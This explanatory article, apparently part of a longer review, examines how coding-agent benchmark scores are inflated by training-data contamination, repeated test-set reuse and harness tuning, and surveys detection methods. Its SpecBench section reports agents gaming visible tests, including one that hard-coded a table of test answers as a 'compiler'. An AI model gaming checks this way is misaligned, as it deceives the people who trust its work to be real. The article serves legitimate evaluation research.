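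What the model saw also matters. The issue reveals little unless the solution is written there. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found 37 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the solution in the issue or its discussion. A model that has seen the fix may be able to reproduce it instead of working it out. A model that has seen the rest of the project learns where things are and how the developers name them, as a programmer does by using Django every day. That advantage is fair if the score is supposed to predict work on Django, but it makes the score misleading as evidence about a company's private code.

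### Searching for the text

Someone with access to the training data can search it for the benchmark's text. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite a study that did this for the coding model StarCoder, using a program to find duplicates and experts to check them. The study found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of the original SWE-bench. Such a search misses paraphrases and translations. A match also doesn't show that the model remembers the text, because models don't remember everything they train on.

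Researchers can also test whether models do better on tasks that overlap more with their training data. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study of two sets of short programming problems that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most and least similar to the training data. Memorization may explain some of this, but problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

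Benchmark makers rarely have access to a model's training data. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a set of 100 new coding tasks, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead compared their tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets. This can show that an author reused a public task, but not whether a task is in a private training set.

Another method checks the probability a model assigns to each next word of a reference solution. If the probabilities are unusually high, the model may have seen the solution before. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that this requires access to those probabilities, which most commercial models don't expose. Routine code also gets high probabilities from a model that has never seen that particular file.

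A canary string is a unique, random piece of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Model developers can then discard any document that contains the string, and a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on such a document. The method works only if the makers add the string before release and everyone who copies the files keeps it. For SWE-bench, canary strings also miss the main source of contamination, the original pull requests on GitHub, which don't contain one. A model could have memorized every fix and still fail to complete the string. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published datasets and strictly filtering training data by canary strings.

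### Asking a model to reproduce the fix

A recall probe requires only the ability to send prompts to the model. One version gives the model the start of a text and asks it to continue. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) used this version on SWE-bench Verified. Models saw the lines just before each change in the developers' fix, without the issue, and were tested on whether they could reproduce the new lines exactly. Claude Opus 4 did so for at least one passage in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. Some of these matches could be good guesses, because about a third of the reference solutions change only one or two lines.

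In February 2026, OpenAI ran a more persistent test, using GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for knowledge of each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, the issue, the reference solution and the tests. Over 15 turns, it could change the system prompt, the question and the opening words of the target model's answer, based on what had worked so far. After each turn, a judge model recorded how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of exposure from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 might have revealed the solution itself, so another judge checked the strong cases for such leaks. OpenAI then manually reviewed the strong examples it published.

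All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID django-11099 and wrote out details of the issue and the fix, including the line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a task from the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a code comment from the patch word for word.
- GPT-5.2 saw part of an issue title about a missing username and produced the exact fix, which also checks for a missing password.

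A task's ID includes the number of the original pull request, so Gemini could have learned the fix from GitHub rather than from a copy of the benchmark. OpenAI published examples of tasks with strong evidence of contamination but did not say how many there were, so the probe shows only that the models had seen some of the tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same probe found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference solution word for word.

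An ordinary run provided the best evidence that exposure can change a grade. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1, a change listed in that version's release notes. An equally skilled model trained without information about Django 4.1 would probably have failed. Removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data wouldn't have prevented this exposure, because release notes are ordinary documentation.

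Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how often newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recall benchmark tasks. Human experts split each issue into pieces and revealed them to the model round by round, from the vaguest to the most specific. After each round, they compared the model's answer with the hidden solution and looked for correct details that they hadn't yet revealed. Every model showed clear evidence of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

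The 18% figure is more convincing than the 65% figure, which includes tasks for which a model gave only the affected file or the general idea of the fix. A good programmer might infer either from half an issue. Running the same procedure on tasks newer than the models would show how often the experts mistook inference for memory.

*Cross-Context Verification* suggests asking for the solution in several separate sessions, on the theory that a model will repeat a memorised answer each time. However, a model would also repeat an obvious one-line fix without having memorised it.

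### Comparing SWE-bench with matched tasks

A control group helps separate memory from skill. Liang and colleagues gave ten models an issue and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks. Some issues mention the file's path, so they also reported results without those issues. They compared Verified with other SWE-bench tasks, with newer issues from the same projects, and with tasks from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas.

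In a related test, the researchers deleted the functions that each fix changes and asked models to write them again from the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the models' output that also occur in the developers' version. A token is a word, a symbol or part of one.

| Tasks | Correct file, o3 | Correct file, Claude Opus 4 | Overlap with the real function, Claude Opus 4 |
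|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 66% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% | 65% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50% | 47% | 18.2% |
| Other popular projects | 47% | 42% | 13.9% |

Liang and colleagues argue that because accuracy is highest on SWE-bench Verified, models remember its tasks especially well. The file test provides little support for this once issues that mention a file path are excluded. Six of the ten models did better on Verified than on other SWE-bench tasks, two did equally well and two did worse.

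Scores drop much more on newer issues from the same projects, to between 13 and 24 points below scores on the other SWE-bench tasks. If the models had learned only about the projects, they should have done about as well on the newer issues, so the drop is evidence that they memorized something about the older tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the newer issues may involve less familiar files. Some of them may also have been in the training data, since Liang and colleagues chose issues newer than the SWE-bench dataset rather than newer than the models.

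Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from five other Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset, and with two monthly batches from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new tasks. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file in the fix for 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 12.2% of BeetleBox tasks.

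That comparison exaggerates the difference. *RepoMirage* (2026) notes that more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified change just one file, and naming every file is harder when there are several. Counting answers that name at least one correct file avoids this problem but favors fixes that span many files.

| Tasks | At least one correct file, issue only | At least one correct file, issue and file list |
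|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Without a list of the project's files, Claude 3.5 did about twice as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the January tasks, which postdate its training data. With the list, it did slightly better on the January tasks. The results for Claude 3.7 are similar. Whatever the model remembered about SWE-bench mostly made up for missing information. A coding agent normally has the file list and can open the files, so this kind of memory may help it much less than the probe suggests.

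The simplest test compares a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, which requires only dates and pass rates. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of a set of 110 tasks created after its release. The gap can't all be attributed to memory, because newer tasks may be harder or come from different projects. Cutoff dates can also be misleading, because developers may use more recent data in later stages of training.

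### Disguising the project

Researchers can change how a task looks to avoid comparing different tasks. Chen and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and classes, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. In Django, for example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They placed a translation program between the agent and the real project, and graded the result with the original tests.

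With all the disguises applied, the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1 and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure. Renaming had the largest effect. By itself it lowered the first three models' pass rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by 0 to 2.0 points. Filtering out or rewriting issue texts would therefore remove little of the advantage from exposure.

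Names also carry meaning for someone who has never seen the project. A class called `QuerySet` probably has something to do with database queries, but renaming it `LedgerSuite` would mislead the reader. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, chose the right file for 62.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with the real file paths and 42.0% with disguised ones. Such a drop could occur because the model can no longer use its memory of the real paths, because the disguised paths are less informative, or both.

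To rule out the second explanation, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise. However, normal variation between runs could easily hide an effect like the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks.

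The number of actions the agent took is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% for GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. If new names made any project harder to understand, the two increases should have been closer. Chen and colleagues also saw larger increases for old, widely used projects, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from knowing the project rather than the particular fix.

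### Why recall does not establish inflation

A model may remember the fix for a bug that it could have solved anyway. In one Django task in the tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent submitted the same patch whether the project was familiar or disguised, so its grade didn't change, but familiarity cut the work from 217 actions to 37.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model scores *S*, remembers the solutions to a share *r* of the tasks and passes all of those. If it couldn't have solved any of them without memory, its score is too high by *r*. If it would have solved them at the same rate as the other tasks, the score is too high by only

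$r \times \frac{1-S}{1-r}$

If a model scores 80% and remembers 18% of the solutions, its score is inflated by 18 points in the first case and about 4 in the second. A recall probe measures *r* at best, so it can't show which case applies.

A model's training data can include most of a test set without any sign that its score is inflated. *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found most of the question-answer pairs from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, in its training data. Anthropic then edited 100 questions or charts by hand to change the answers while keeping the difficulty about the same. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the edited versions than on the originals. If the edited versions were slightly easier, they could hide a small benefit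 from memorization, but a large benefit is unlikely.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a model never saw a task. The tester may not have found the right prompt, or the model's training may make it less likely to recite text. The model may also recall some material only when the relevant code is in its context, as may have happened with `edit_only`.

Comparing an agent's patches with the reference solutions has the same weakness. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark that also uses open-source projects, Claude Opus 4.7 got similarity scores of 0.10 and 0.16 on two measures, where a score near 1 would suggest a copy. The low scores are good evidence against word-for-word copying, but an agent that remembers the idea of a fix and writes its own code would also get a low score. *SWE Atlas* acknowledges that the check can't rule out exposure.

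### What labs disclose about their own scores

Labs now attach warnings to some of their scores. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI put an asterisk on the SWE-Bench Pro score in its April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization." Readers can't tell from a warning like this how much of the score depends on memory.

In Anthropic's check for Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model compares each patch with the reference solution and estimates, from 0 to 1, the probability that the tested model had memorised the solution. Copied code and distinctive comments raise the estimate, while similarities that any competent programmer would produce don't count. A simpler program also looks for comments that match word for word. According to the same site's page on SWE-bench, Anthropic removes a task from every model's score if the check flags it for any model.

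Claude Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 9.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Removing the 8–15% of tasks that the check for copying flagged at a cutoff of 0.7 reduced these leads by at most 3.5 points. Copying that the check can detect therefore explains only a small part of the lead on SWE-Bench Pro and at most about a third of it on Multilingual.

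The comparison is weaker evidence about the absolute scores, because one model's lead over the other stays the same if both benefit equally from memory. The check also covers only the finished patch, so it can miss a model that remembered where the bug was and then wrote its own fix. A patch that matches the reference solution nearly always passes, so the check removes mostly passes. This can lower a model's score even if it would have solved those tasks without memory.

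It isn't always clear which tasks a published score includes. Ganhotra quotes a footnote from the Claude Opus 4.7 release saying that Anthropic's checks "flag a subset of problems" in three SWE-bench sets. He complains that labs keep reporting their headline numbers anyway, but *SWE Atlas* describes the same release as leaving the flagged tasks out of those numbers. Publishing scores both with and without the flagged tasks would remove the doubt.

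BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, and Anthropic measured how much of it Claude Mythos Preview could answer from memory. The model scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning. But in some of the longer answers without tools, it worked towards the solution from general knowledge. Only 15.1% of the short answers were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. If the model remembered 15.1% of the answers across the whole benchmark, its 86.9% score would be about 2 points too high, assuming it would otherwise have found those answers as often as the others, or 15 points too high, assuming it would have found none of them.

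Anthropic left out its score on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images. It had found many of the images in its training data, but couldn't make enough equally difficult variants to estimate how much this had affected the score.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Labels for individual tasks would also help. OpenAI published its audit conclusions without such labels, so other developers can't recalculate their scores on the tasks OpenAI considered sound.

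## Measuring the inflation from repeated use of one test set

Adaptive overfitting can inflate a benchmark score even if no model has trained on the tasks and nobody has cheated. When developers keep the versions of an agent that score well on one test set, they select partly for skill and partly for luck or a fit to those particular tasks.

Repeated use of one test set inflates scores when a team publishes the best of many versions, or when it tunes the harness and prompts on the test tasks. Training a model on environments that resemble the benchmark has a related effect but is harder to detect, because the model improves at the whole type of task, not just the tasks in the set.

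### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose a team makes 100 variants of an agent, each of which would solve 50% of all tasks of a certain kind. On a benchmark with 500 such tasks, each variant's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. If the variants' scores are independent, the team can expect the best one to score about 2.5 standard errors above the average, or about 55.6%. The extra 5.6 points are due to chance, and the same variant would score about 50% on new tasks.

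The expected luck, in percentage points, grows slowly with the number of variants and quickly as the test set shrinks:

| Variants tried | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 7.2 | 1.6 |

Rerunning the winning prompt on the same tasks removes only some of this luck. If the high score came from random variation between runs, it will probably drop in the second run. But if the prompt happens to suit these 500 tasks, it will score well on them every time, and the problem can be detected only by testing it on other tasks.

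Real variants usually share a model and most of a harness, so they tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If every pair of variants' scores has correlation *ρ*, the expected luck is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.8 would cut the 5.6 points to 2.5. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That is a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the 5.6 points to about 3.5. Agents that differ only in a line of the prompt may be more alike than these classifiers, although random differences between runs lower the correlation between their scores.

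Choosing the best attempt separately for each task raises scores much more. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The models averaged 67.6% with one attempt per task, and 82.0% with five attempts when the benchmark's own tests were used to pick a correct one. Neither the models nor the harness had changed. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state how many attempts the agent had and whether the grader helped choose among them.

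### Why feedback makes the problem worse

The calculation for 100 variants assumes that the team wrote them all before it saw any scores. For a fixed list like this, the chance that one variant's score is off by more than *ε* is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, where *n* is the number of tasks. The chance that at least one of *k* variants is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this to a small probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

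$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$

The possible error therefore grows very slowly with the number of variants, in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). With 500 tasks and *δ* at 5%, it is 9.1 points for 100 variants and 11.4 points for 10,000.

A team that looks at each score before writing the next variant can't use this formula. Its later variants depend on the test set, so the guarantee has to cover every variant it might have written after every possible series of scores. A score on *n* tasks can take *n* + 1 values, so there are up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ series of scores before the last of *k* variants. Replacing log *k* with the logarithm of that number, roughly *k* log *n*, raises the possible error to about √(*k*/*n*), up to a logarithmic factor.

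*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that produces an error of this size. An attacker submits *k* random answer sheets to a test of *n* yes-or-no questions, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept sheet is right slightly more than half the time, by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. When the votes are added up, this advantage grows in proportion to the number of sheets, while the random noise grows only with its square root. The final sheet therefore beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*).

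On a test with 500 questions, 100 random answer sheets are enough to reach a score of about 60%, and 500 sheets are enough to reach about 71%. The best single sheet out of 500 would score only about 57%. On new questions, all of these methods would be right half the time.

A harness can combine lucky results by sending each type of task to whichever prompt did best on it. This is similar to voting on random answers, though nobody builds an agent by doing that. Agent developers also get far more information than the total score, including which tasks failed and the records of the runs. The √(*k*/*n*) error is a worst case, however, and a team that makes sensible changes for general reasons should end up well below it.

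### Leaderboards that reveal less

One defence is to limit what developers learn from the test set. If the answers they have received fit into *b* bits, there are at most $2^b$ variants they could try next, and the possible error is about √(*b*/*n*) for a test set of *n* tasks. Each exact score on 500 tasks reveals about 9 bits.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used this idea to design a reusable held-out set. Developers work on the training data and send candidates to a server that has the held-out data. The server compares each candidate's average result on the two sets. If the averages are close, it only confirms this, and otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added. Developers whose results hold up learn almost nothing about the held-out data, so the number of questions the server can safely answer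 grows exponentially with *n*. Only overfitted candidates use up the budget, which is at most quadratic in *n*.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, is simpler. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many entries they submit. For *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with *k*. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard.

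Agent benchmarks are too small for this guarantee to help much. With 500 tasks and 100 submissions, the expression comes to 0.28, or 28 percentage points, before any constant factor. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small test sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that when participants have several accounts, the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

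Both methods also require someone other than the agent's developers to do the grading. SWE-bench Verified hides its tests from the agent, but the developers can see them and run all 500 tasks as often as they like. A restricted leaderboard could protect a set like the 858 tasks that SWE-Bench Pro held back, but not a benchmark that anyone can download.

### Comparing an old set with a fresh one

To measure inflation that has already happened, an evaluator builds a fresh set by the old set's procedure, with the same sources, filters and instructions to reviewers. The evaluator then runs the same systems on both sets in the same harness and with the same budget. A drop on the fresh set could mean that the old score was inflated or that the new tasks are harder, so the evaluator subtracts the drop of a reference group that had no chance to overfit to the old set:

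$I = (S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{fresh}}) - (R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{fresh}})$

*S* is the score of the system under test and *R* is the average score of the reference group. If the system's score falls from 80% to 70% and the reference group's average falls from 50% to 46%, the estimated inflation is 10 − 4, or 6 points. This estimate includes any benefit from exposure.

The formula follows from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* splits the difference between old and new results into an adaptivity gap, a distribution gap (the new examples are systematically harder or easier) and random sampling error. The reference group provides an estimate of the distribution gap.

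With 500 tasks in each set, the 6-point estimate has a standard error of about 4 points if the four scores are independent. The error is somewhat smaller if the model and the reference group tend to fail the same tasks, but 500 tasks are still too few to measure an inflation of 2 or 3 points.

A good reference group is hard to find for agents. Models older than SWE-bench solve almost none of its tasks, so their scores can hardly fall. To measure only the effect of harness tuning, an evaluator can compare the same model in the tuned harness and in one that nobody tuned on the benchmark. Whatever the model remembers from training should help about equally in both harnesses and mostly cancel out.

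Subtracting percentage points also assumes that harder tasks lower every system's score by the same number of points. Recht and colleagues tested classifiers on new images for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Using the weaker one as the reference gives the best classifier an inflation of −9.6 points, which makes no sense. Comparing errors instead suggests that the best classifier declined more, since its errors rose 2.8-fold and the weaker one's only 1.9-fold.

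Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing reference systems that score close to the one under test. They can also repeat the calculation with odds (the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks) and check whether the answer changes much. In the example with the 80% model, applying the reference group's drop in odds gives a predicted fresh score of 77.3% and an estimated inflation of 7.3 points instead of 6.

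Overfitting can also add little to a score that is already near the top of the scale. A model that would score 97% without overfitting can gain at most 3 points from it, so the lack of a gap on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that the model's developers were careful not to overfit.

Difficulty can also drift because the fresh tasks are usually more recent. New bug reports may involve versions of a library that the older reference models never saw in training. Those models would do worse for a reason that doesn't affect newer ones, and the subtraction would hide some real inflation. Recht and colleagues reduced this problem for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, by using photos uploaded around the same time as the originals. Even so, small choices in cleaning the data greatly affected the scores. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photos, the classifiers almost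 recovered their original scores.

In the cleanest design, the benchmark's makers collect all the tasks at once, split them at random and keep half secret for several years. Both halves are then equally hard, apart from chance differences, so the design needs no reference group.

### What earlier replications found

After researchers had spent almost ten years improving classifiers on the same ImageNet test photos, Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photos. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the classifiers' ranking barely changed. Each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If the later classifiers' lead came from tuning on the test images, they should have lost more accuracy than the earlier ones, but they lost less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images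 were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop.

Kaggle provides a cleaner test because it splits most of its test sets at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public score throughout a competition, but the private score decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Even among the top submissions, the gap that might be due to overfitting was typically less than one percentage point.

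The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or non-random splits. One competition had only 90 public test examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, nearly half of them from Django, so it looks more like the exceptions than the typical competition.

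*MLE-bench* (2024), which tests agents on old Kaggle competitions, found that contestants' submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboards, so it compares agents with the private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also shows large gaps between public and private scores in several competitions.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment for language models with GSM8K. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that matched the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers. To check the difficulty, people were given 15 minutes on each set. They solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were either released before GSM8K or trained on older data, did about equally well on both sets.

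Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the overfitted models had real skill. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Much of the gap may come from exposure to the old problems in training, because it was larger for models that assigned a higher probability to their text. The leading models' results are weaker evidence against overfitting than they seem, since the best of these models already scored over 95% on GSM8K and had little room for a gap.

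Several things probably protected the older benchmarks. Competing models made similar mistakes, so one was less likely to come out ahead by luck. According to Blum and Hardt, researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. The test sets were also large. ImageNet's has 50,000 images, compared with 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Mania and colleagues calculate that, with a test set of ImageNet's size, 257,397 classifiers chosen in advance could all score within one point of their true accuracy with 95% probability.

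### Harness tuning

Developers can now tune a harness automatically. A model reads the records of an agent's failed runs, rewrites the prompts, tools or control code, reruns the tasks and repeats the process. Some researchers then report the tuned harness's score on the same tasks. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta-Harness, whose developers searched for a harness and scored it on the same Terminal-Bench 2 tasks.

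Xia and colleagues tuned harnesses with four methods on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, then tested them on DeepSWE v1.1, a separate set of 113 coding tasks. All runs used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. "Gained" is how many percentage points came from tasks that the agent failed with the original harness but solved with the tuned one, and "lost" is the reverse.

| Harness | Score on DeepSWE | Gained | Lost |
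|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2% | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0 | 9.7 |

Meta-Harness improved the agent on the tuning tasks but made it worse on DeepSWE. Xia and colleagues' method, TransHarness, keeps only changes that don't depend on the solution to a particular task, and it raised the score by 3.2 points. With fewer tuning tasks, it lowered the score, by 3.2 points with 25 tasks and by 2.4 points with 50. Because there are only 113 test tasks, any one of these differences could be due to chance, so the general pattern is more informative than the order of the methods.

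Harness changes are more likely to hurt strong agents. If an agent solves a share *p* of the tasks, and a change rescues a share *r* of its failures but breaks a share *q* of its successes, the score changes by

$\Delta = (1-p)r - pq$

Meta-Harness turned about 47% of the failures into successes and about 23% of the successes into failures. At the same rates, an agent that started at 50% would have gained about 12 points. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs, but a model that starts with a higher score has fewer failures to fix and more successes to lose, so a harness that helped last year's model can hurt this year's.

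*HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.4 and then ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compared with a basic harness, the tuned harness raised Claude's score from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tuning tasks and from 70.2% to 73.6% on held-out tasks. With the basic harness as the reference, the old-versus-fresh formula gives an inflation of 8.0 − 3.4, or 4.6 points, so more than half of the gain on the tuning tasks didn't carry over to the held-out tasks. The overall scores imply that the tuning tasks made up about a tenth of the set, so a handful of tasks may be responsible for the difference.

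Tuning can also favour one typical answer over finding a correct one in many attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested a harness that chose between prompts by rules such as whether a dataset's labels averaged more than 40 characters. On three new text-classification datasets, it was at best slightly more accurate than the basic harness when each had one attempt per question. When each had 64 attempts, the share of questions it got right at least once was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than the basic harness's.

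Other results are more encouraging. *AutoSaddler* (2026) took harnesses tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 and tested them with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. Its own harness raised Haiku's score from 30.0% to 35.6%, though two rival methods added less than 2 points. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports gains on some of six outside benchmarks, with mixed results on a set of legal tasks. It chose its final harness by results on separate validation tasks, even though an earlier version had scored higher on the Terminal-Bench evaluation tasks.

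Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that the gains from automatic tuning on Terminal-Bench 2.1 did not generalise to tasks not used for tuning, and that tuning did worse than spending the same computation on repeated attempts. Long games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, adapting the harness to each game beat repeatedly refining the agent's play by 80%. A close fit isn't necessarily a flaw in this case, because the aim may be to adapt to the particular game.

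A leaderboard of harnesses is therefore less likely to survive a change of tasks than the ImageNet ranking was. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose harnesses on six benchmarks and found that their ranking changed with both the model and the benchmark. Anyone who publishes a tuned harness should test it on tasks that played no part in the tuning, and preferably on a different benchmark too. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tested on both held-out tasks and five benchmarks left out of the first stage of tuning.

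### Agents that tune their own work to visible tests

An agent can overfit within a single task if it can see some of the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. For a database, each visible test checks one feature, such as joining or grouping tables, while the hidden tests combine features, as a real query would. The written specification requires everything in both sets, and a reference program passes all the tests. The measure is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

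Agents based on each of the models tested passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under each of three ways of organising the search for a solution. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of the test inputs and their answers.

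More search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Codex's gap was largest when it kept the version with the best visible score, as expected if selection favors luck and shortcuts. But for OpenCode, the same strategy did better on the hidden tests than a search through many branches, so selection doesn't always make the problem worse.

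A gap doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gamed the visible tests, though Zhao and colleagues interpret any gap that way. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an honest agent with limited skill would also show a gap. The larger gaps of weaker models fit this explanation. The gap of an agent that worked from the specification without seeing any tests would show how much comes from difficulty alone. SpecBench also measures what happens within a task, so it can't show how much developers have inflated a benchmark's scores by reusing it.

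### Training on tasks like the test

Reinforcement learning on benchmark-like tasks is a different problem, because it can raise a score even if developers hold back every test task. The training tasks can closely resemble the test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some platforms for running benchmarks, such as Harbor, are also used for training. Along with real engineering skills, a model may learn habits that help mainly in the benchmark's format, such as never asking a question or always submitting something.

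A new test set built by the same procedure as the original would reward the same benchmark-specific habits. A model could score 80% on both sets, making the estimated inflation zero, and still do much worse on other software work. Its score would be accurate for benchmark-style tasks but would overstate its general engineering skill.

The reassuring results from older benchmarks therefore apply only partly to agent benchmarks. They give good reason to believe that a large lead between independently developed models will survive on fresh tasks of the same kind, but little reason to trust a lead of two or three points on a few hundred public tasks, especially if one team tuned its harness on them. They also don't rule out inflation from training on similar tasks, because ImageNet classifiers were trained on images much like the test images, and the researchers who replicated the benchmark did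 not count this as overfitting. Those classifiers still lost more than 10 points on new photos that were only slightly harder. Roelofs and colleagues suspected that differences between test data and new data were a more pressing problem than reuse of the test set.

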